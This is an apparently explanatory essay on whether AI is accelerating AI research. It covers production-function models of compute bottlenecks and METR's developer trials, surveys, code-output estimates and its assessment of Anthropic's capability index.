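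The limit set by Amdahl's law also rises as AIs learn to do more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1% advance in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. If μ is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the human share and so doubles the limit. Nobody knows μ for AI research, and the model leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

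The idea of a moving limit has some historical support. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much of US productivity growth came from automating new tasks rather than from improving the machines on tasks already automated. It estimates that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

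In the same model, the remaining human tasks can hold growth back for decades. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks *weak links* and include them in the production of ideas as well as goods. If automation continues as it has in the past, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

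These dates are a poor guide to AI companies, which could automate their own research long before the rest of the economy automates. But the forecast has a similar shape to Greenblatt's, with small gains for a long time and a steep rise at the end. Amdahl's law is therefore a good reason to expect modest gains from partial automation, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay modest, since that requires the human share to stop shrinking.

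### Two formulas for scarce compute

Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up fields such as pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking. He expects a much smaller speedup in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research involves both thinking and experiments. The researcher who tries five options saves the ten hours of thought it would take to choose one, but she needs chips to run all five.

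Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because beyond some point AI progress may not be able to speed up without more computing power.

Whether such a point exists depends on the production function. Greenblatt's April formula for the software speed-up (S), S = L^0.55 × C^0.45, has the Cobb–Douglas form, so a large enough labour speed-up (L) can produce any software speed-up, even if experiment compute (C) doesn't grow.

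A *constant-elasticity* function adds a parameter for how easily one input can replace the other, the *elasticity of substitution*, σ:

S = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. Below 1, a shortage of either input puts a ceiling on what the other can achieve. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1. If experiment compute hasn't grown, so that C = 1, the formula reduces to

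S = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/L)

This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of the human tasks. S cannot exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, however fast the staff become. The table compares the functions with the same weights and no extra compute.

| Labour speed-up | Software speed-up, Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
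| 40 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Ceiling | none | 24 | 2.2 |

The three functions give almost the same result at a labour speed-up of 1.6, Greenblatt's estimate for engineers in spring 2026, so even good measurements from that period could not have distinguished between them. At a speed-up of 40, they differ by more than a factor of three.

If σ = 0.5 and software accounts for two thirds of progress, faster labour can make overall progress at most 1.8 times as fast. Evidence that faster labour alone had doubled the pace of overall progress would rule out this version of the argument. METR's estimate for Anthropic would be such evidence, except that extra experiment compute may explain part of the acceleration.

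Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of AI companies. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by putting a growing share of their research budgets into compute. Their 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling.

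They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest training runs. Computing has become cheaper, but those runs have grown so much that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. With this measure, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no amount of extra labour makes up for a lack of experiments.

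Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

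Greenblatt replies, as he did in 2025, that good engineers can make each experiment use less compute. If they halve the compute per experiment, C effectively doubles, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 2.2 to 4.4.

The size of the savings depends on where they come from. If the code for a calculation already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, engineers can at most double its speed. Learning from smaller experiments could save far more. If results at a thousandth of full size carried over reliably, a company could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment uses. But better training methods don't add experiments by Whitfill and Wu's second measure, because the company also uses those methods in its largest runs and has enough compute for only as many experiments of that size as before.

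### Slow corporations

Greenblatt also has a more general reply, a thought experiment about an AI company with much less labour. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
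| Quality of staff | Nobody better than today's median | As at a leading AI company | Everyone world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AIs that match the best human researcher and work 50 times as fast.

Greenblatt thinks SlowCorp would do terribly, and he guesses that NormalCorp could match its progress in a tenth of the time or less. He expects AutomatedCorp to make software progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times, because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Anyone who agrees about SlowCorp but expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at roughly the amount that companies happen to have now.

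The two production functions can test this symmetry. Because large teams are harder to coordinate, Greenblatt counts five times the staff as about 3 times the labour at the lower step, and 50 times the staff as about 3 times the labour at the upper step. Combined with the 50-fold difference in time, this makes labour fall or rise by a factor of roughly 150. The table uses the same weights as before and leaves out the differences in quality.

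| Elasticity of substitution | How much slower SlowCorp is than NormalCorp | How much faster AutomatedCorp is than NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 52 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 16 times | 16 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 83 times | 2.2 times |

The two steps match only for the Cobb–Douglas function. As compute becomes harder to replace with labour than that function assumes, SlowCorp does worse and AutomatedCorp gains less. So a sceptic can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only about twice as fast as NormalCorp. A strong intuition about SlowCorp could even be a sign that the ceiling on AutomatedCorp's gains is low.

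Greenblatt anticipated this objection and illustrated it with wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. He doubts that AI research works this way, because its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without taking the field out of some narrow range where both compute and labour matter. This is a good answer if raw computing power is what counts, but a weaker one if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, because those have become more expensive over the same period.

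He also imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could run the same thought experiment and wrongly conclude that returns run out at their own amount of labour. Humans have no obvious reason to think their own position is special. This is a fair argument against being confident in a low ceiling, but it doesn't establish a speed-up of 20, since someone unsure about σ should give some weight to every row of the table.

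The thought experiment also has little bearing on the gains from today's AIs. AutomatedCorp has replaced its whole research staff with AIs as good as the best humans, so even a 20x speed-up there is compatible with Greenblatt's small estimates for partial automation.

### The judgement of senior researchers

Another objection is that AI companies already have enough engineering but are short of good decisions. A sceptic put this to Greenblatt in an exchange on LessWrong when OpenAI's o1 was among the best public models. The sceptic divided the labour of AI research into routine programming, harder design and optimisation, new ideas, and the choice of which ideas a company should bet on. A few senior researchers make that last choice. They can think only so fast, and they need results from large experiments to decide well.

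On this view, running ten times as many small experiments adds little. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and small experiments may also miss methods that turn out to be important. For example, reinforcement learning would hardly have taught reasoning to a model as weak as GPT-2, because the model would almost never have reached a correct answer to reward. A new method also has to work with the rest of the training system, which takes someone who understands the whole system.

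The sceptic concluded that AI without human-level generality might double a company's labour productivity but would not multiply it by ten. If engineers' time were the main constraint, companies with that much money would already have hired more engineers.

Greenblatt answered that most of the labour in AI research is engineering. People with relevant experience had told him that taste matters somewhat, but plenty of researchers have it and fast execution matters at least as much. AI companies also seem to want good engineers about as much as they want research scientists. No company can hire engineers who work ten times as fast, around the clock, for almost nothing. He expected AIs to be very fast engineers with passable judgement, which would help a lot because people would not have to step in so often.

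Another commenter objected that studies comparing old and new training methods consistently find that the new ones work better at every model size. The sceptic replied that the advantage might still be much larger on large models, in which case small experiments would not show which methods matter most. There is some evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods made pretraining 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models.

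Greenblatt and a commenter also argued about whether AI engineers would use up chips that experiments need. Greenblatt calculated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to an employee's salary. The commenter calculated that spending the same amount on experiments would give each copy roughly one good chip, and doubted that 50 unreliable researchers with one chip each would beat a few excellent researchers with tens of thousands of chips. Greenblatt expected companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AIs. The cost of running AIs has since grown. At the rate Patel reports for late August 2026, the usage of each of OpenAI's heaviest users would cost about $2.5 million a year.

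Later results have weakened part of the sceptic's case. The sceptic saw practically no improvement in AIs' judgement between GPT-3 and o1, and doubted that AIs could produce real innovations without human-level generality. AIs have since solved a Millennium Prize problem, and newer models did clearly better than older ones in Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step. But when researchers had chosen well, the models still rarely improved on their choices, and Greenblatt himself expected the best experts to remain better than AIs at using expensive compute for several years.

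The two positions have therefore moved closer on judgement, but the labour speed-up is still in dispute. Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55 is below the sceptic's limit of about 2, and Cotra's November estimate of around 10 is far above it. If Cotra is right, a few people's judgement held Anthropic back much less than the sceptic expected.

### Easy gains and then a wall

All the formulas so far treat AI as something that makes staff faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider AIs that improve software by themselves. They compare these AIs to robots that pick apples but cannot reach the top of the tree. Each apple is a possible improvement. The robots find the low apples quickly and cheaply, while people can find apples at any height. The share of apples left on the tree is

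λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the AIs' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and AIs, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and AIs can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the AIs can reach half of the apples and find those ten times as fast as a human team that costs the same, and that the team alone would pick 63% of the apples in a year (r_H = 1). The company gets the most apples for its money by starting with the AIs. For the price of 2.6 months of the team's work, they pick 44% of the apples, which would take the team seven months. After that, the few low apples left are so hard to find that people pick more for the same money. Even with an unlimited budget, the AIs alone would stop at 50%, which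 the team alone would pass after a little over eight months.

In this model, a new AI gives progress a one-time boost. Once the AIs have found the easy improvements, people find the same proportion of the remaining ones each month as before. In Greenblatt's formulas, by contrast, AI that makes staff faster raises the pace of progress for as long as they use it.

Most of the evidence for the model comes from optimisation projects up to the spring of 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Two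 of the AI systems' improvements saved about 1% each, whereas a new training method that people invented saved 21%.

In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the AIs contribute about a week of professional work to a well-studied problem, and in another, around a month. They cite Greenblatt's own trial on a hard research task, which matches the lower figure. They stress that these gains aren't additive, so running the agent twice does not produce two weeks of progress.

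Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, describes a similar pattern in costs. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. A company therefore solves many problems cheaply and then quickly reaches ones its agents can't solve. In July, METR (2026) therefore proposed measuring agents by the amount of spending at which people catch up with them. That amount will probably be lower on problems that other agents have already worked on.

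This may explain why some benchmark results look so much better than the progress they lead to. The training code that Mythos Preview made 52 times as fast must have had many easy improvements left, since a skilled person can make it four times as fast within a working day. Code that a company's engineers have spent years improving has fewer easy improvements left.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a similar stall could affect a whole field. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. As that process becomes almost free, training becomes up to twice as efficient, and then progress depends on the other process. They call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with the basic design of models.

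The obvious reply is that the robots grow. Better training methods produce more capable AIs, which can reach higher apples. Cunningham and Shetty include this in a second version of their model, where λ depends on how many apples people and AIs have picked so far. AIs can then keep improving themselves without further human work if

f(λ) × β > 1

where f(λ) is the density of apples just above the AIs' current reach and β is how much extra height each apple provides. If there are many improvements slightly beyond what today's AIs can find, each generation makes it possible to build a more capable one. If there are few, the process stalls until people find something new.

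The model allows for both rapid self-improvement and stagnation, and the outcome depends on a density that nobody has measured. In the model's terms, Jack Clark's claim that AI research rarely needs radically new ideas means that most of the apples hang low. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that this is true of some areas, such as finding better prompts, but that in pretraining most of the apples hang high, because testing a change is slow and expensive.

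They also acknowledge that the model leaves out AI's help to human researchers, which is most of what Greenblatt's estimates measure. They expect AIs' independent work to matter more than this help in the long run, but are not sure which matters more now. Each human discovery can also put further discoveries within the AIs' reach. And if companies release better models every few months, separate jumps will look like a steady acceleration.

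A company could keep some of its teams on an older model to test whether AI mainly makes researchers faster or mainly finds easy improvements. If it mainly makes researchers faster, those teams should stay well ahead of their pace before AI. If it mainly finds easy improvements, they should fall back towards that pace within months, as the older model runs out of improvements it can find.

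## How much AI tools speed up researchers

Every formula in this dispute starts from the labour speed-up. For Anthropic in 2026, estimates range from Greenblatt's 1.55 in April to Cotra's 10 in November. The models improved a lot between those months, but estimates for the same month also differ widely, depending on whether researchers timed people at work, asked them how much AI helped, or counted the code they wrote.

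### Time saved and value gained

One way to measure a speed-up is to ask people how long their work would have taken without AI. This usually overstates the speed-up because people take on work that AI makes easy, like the charts and small tools in the earlier example. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguished three measures. *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster AI lets people do the work they did before they had it. *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. *Uplift in value* is how many times more hours they would need without AI to produce the same value, which is essentially the labour speed-up.

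In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document takes her an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. She completes 4 documents a day either way, but AI raises her code changes from 0.8 to 4 a day.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Her old day's work takes 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8 | 1.67 |
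| Value, if value = √(documents × code changes) | Value rises from 1.79 to 4 | 2.24 |
| New tasks | Her new day's work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8 | 3 |

Under simple assumptions, the three always come in this order. Economists find the same result when they measure the cost of living. When some prices fall, an index based on what people used to buy understates their gain because it leaves out their switch to the cheaper goods, while an index based on what they buy now overstates the gain.

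Uplift on new tasks can exceed the true gain by any factor. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call the worst cases "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have done by hand but now do in large numbers because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each would once have taken him months, but he had made almost none before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

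The ordering holds only if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. METR's best-known experiment suggests that people often don't know how much AI helps them.

### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their usual work on large open-source projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience. The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and completed 246 of them, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers chose each task before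 the coin flip, so they could not switch to work that suited AI better.

The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI would affect their time.

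Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

This result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. The study tested models from early 2025 on people working in mature code they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. One developer who said they took part could believe that AI had been slowing them down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. They had also kept some tasks out of the trial. Some seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and others were large and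 open-ended, where AI might have helped more. The gap between what participants believed and what the study measured remains more relevant, because most later estimates rely on what people believe.

The same reluctance to work without AI undermined the follow-up. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a similar trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, this time paying them $50 an hour. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, or worked 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new developers took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers extends to 38% less time, or 1.6 times as fast.

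Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its figures, but that the data were only very weak evidence of its size, and began to redesign the study.

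One of the new designs gives everyone the same task. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the whole labour speed-up. The task also suits AI unusually well, because it is easy to check whether the script runs faster.

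### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and a company can run one on models that outsiders cannot use. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the value question was worded. In one version, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

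Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may lean towards those with strong views on AI.

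Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have been smaller or less detailed. In February 2026, fewer than 20 people estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a median estimate of 2 times and a mean of 2.5 times. Answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, and a few high answers can raise the mean a lot in such a small group. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and criticised the staff survey in it for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

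Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a lower estimate that February, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models provided perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up", compared with 5% six months earlier. If he meant overall progress, Greenblatt's April formula implies a labour speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6, below the median answer from Anthropic staff.

The next survey was the March poll of 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, conducted on the chat service Slack. The median answer was about 4 times, and so was the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers. The question excluded projects that people took up only because of AI, but respondents may still have counted extra work of little value within their usual projects. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would make their answers closer to uplift on new tasks.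 Anthropic warned that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

By the autumn, the figure in the informal staff reports that Cotra cited had reached about 12. This figure deserves less weight than the March poll because it is unclear what people were comparing.

The growth in these answers is easier to believe than their size. The median doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and METR's pilot found a similar gain between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, though only on one task. Todd also describes a separate Anthropic survey of 18 researchers that supports this trend. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6.

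### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code avoids the problem of biased answers. In the last quarter of 2025, contributors to Anthropic's codebase merged 2.5 times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the labour speed-up implied by the eightfold rise. He gave the estimate as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

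Kwa starts from a Cobb–Douglas function in which researchers produce value from code and from everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If AI helps only with code, then

labour speed-up L = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, the labour speed-up is √8, or 2.83.

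The ceilings in the previous section depended heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa applies the same idea to code and other work, but finds that σ makes very little difference once the growth in code output is known.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
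| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and they would have most of the week free for other things. When σ is high, researchers code nearly all day, so a much smaller gain per hour would produce the same amount of code.

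If σ were zero, code output could at most double, because researchers would have no use for more code than their other work could keep up with. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck within an individual researcher's job, if the new code is useful. The rise does not show whether the company is short of compute for experiments.

The main difficulty is judging how useful the new code is. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than code where mistakes are serious, and when Kwa allows for this, his estimate of the labour speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the labour speed-up is between 1.8 and 2.1.

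Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Code output more than tripled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones.

Some of the code may do something new that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also write more code than they need because coding with AI is fun. But his calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, 2.83 becomes 3.2. His central estimate was about 2.5, and he thought the figure was probably above 2.

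His colleague Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush suggested that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase may be closer to 2.5 times. That gives a labour speed-up of 1.6 by Kwa's formula, close to Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.55 for all technical work.

The share of time spent on coding matters about as much. The table applies Kwa's simple formula to several values of both.

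| Growth in useful code | Labour speed-up if coding took 30% of the time before AI | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Rush's suggestion) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4.4 times (allowing for wordiness) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 times (every line counts) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code. Anthropic describes it as the output of "the typical engineer", but a few people who run many agents at once could raise the average a lot even if most of their colleagues produced no more than before.

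Kwa guessed that overall progress would double at a labour speed-up of around 3.5, which he thought could happen within about a year. Greenblatt puts this threshold at 5.3. The figures differ because Kwa cites Greenblatt's formula in support of his estimate but uses only its first step, S = L^0.55, which makes software progress twice as fast at a labour speed-up of 3.5. Greenblatt's second step accounts for training compute and reduces the overall speed-up to 1.67. With both steps, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the labour speed-up gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4.

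### The range for spring 2026

The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. In METR's trials, developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so the results are closer to uplift on old tasks, which understates the gain in value. The second trial also lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Surveys about speed tend to measure uplift on new tasks, which overstates the gain. The participants also differ. An open-source developer who knows a project very well has less to gain than an Anthropic researcher who has newer models and works at a company that has rebuilt its tools around them.

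METR's findings allow a rough correction of Anthropic's fourfold figure. In METR's survey, the median estimate for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median estimates for value. If Anthropic's staff were also thinking of speed, their estimate corresponds to a 1.9- to 2.7-fold increase in value. The developers in the 2025 trial also overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, believing that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. Correcting for both reduces the fourfold figure to between 1.3 and 1.8.

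Applying both in full is probably too harsh, because Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had, and the wording of the March poll should already have removed some of the low-value work. Together with the estimates from code output, this suggests a labour speed-up at Anthropic of 1.5 to 3 in spring 2026, with about 2 a reasonable middle estimate. Greenblatt's 1.55 is at the bottom of this range. By his April formula, the range implies an overall speed-up of about 1.2 to 1.55.

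Todd reaches a similar conclusion from what the models could do. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%, and most research is messier than those tasks. He thinks such a model should automate less than half of a researcher's work, which by Amdahl's law means a speed-up of less than 2x. He says the speed-up could be larger if researchers switch to projects that need huge amounts of basic engineering.

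The range for the autumn is much wider. The corrections that reduce 4 to between 1.3 and 2.7 would reduce the informal figure of 12 to between 4 and 8. METR's pilot suggests a lower number. If Opus 4.6 gave a labour speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6, and Fable 5 made all work another 1.8 times as fast, the combined speed-up would be 2.5 to 2.9. That is probably too high for Fable 5, because AI is less suited to most research than to speeding up a script. But Anthropic's internal models in the autumn may have been considerably better than Fable 5.

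METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, instead of asking employees how much faster they are. In METR's own survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to act on the answer. To get more honest answers, METR would like to repeat the question with some chance that respondents really lose their tools for a month.

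## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

Helping staff work faster matters for this argument only if AI models improve faster as a result. Researchers can try to measure this directly by comparing how quickly new models improved before and after AI began to help much, then working out what else changed in the same period. This method doesn't rely on how productive people feel. But capability has no natural unit, and AI help, computing power and training methods have all changed at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

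### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR called its access unprecedented. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. But according to Lorica, the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

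Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. In an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. AI companies do give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering.

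The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published report. METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kinds are missing but can't check what the missing evidence shows.

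Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the conclusion was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

### How the capability index works

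The main public evidence is a single score for each model, on an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is needed because no single benchmark can track progress for long enough. Older models all score close to zero on a hard test, and newer models all score close to 100% on an easy one.

The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses *item response theory*, a statistical method best known from exams. The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In a simple version,

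expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The table shows the scores this would give on two imaginary benchmarks, with a = 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

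Suppose one model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and another scores 73% on the harder one. If the benchmarks are 20 points apart, the second model is 20 points more capable, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark. But we can only know the size of that gap if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

Anthropic's index has few such links. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, the internal and external data are so sparsely connected that Anthropic's scores can't be directly compared with the public ones. Anthropic also changed the set of tests, using 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the scores on the new chart had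 shifted slightly.

Small shifts hardly affect the ranking of models, but they matter more for an estimate of acceleration, which compares distances on the scale. If the hardest benchmarks are only weakly linked to the older ones, the estimated distance between this year's models and last year's could easily be too large or too small.

### The estimate of a doubling

METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart shows a recent rise of about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier. METR also considered the redacted evidence in reaching its broader conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed. For that conclusion, Mowshowitz gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

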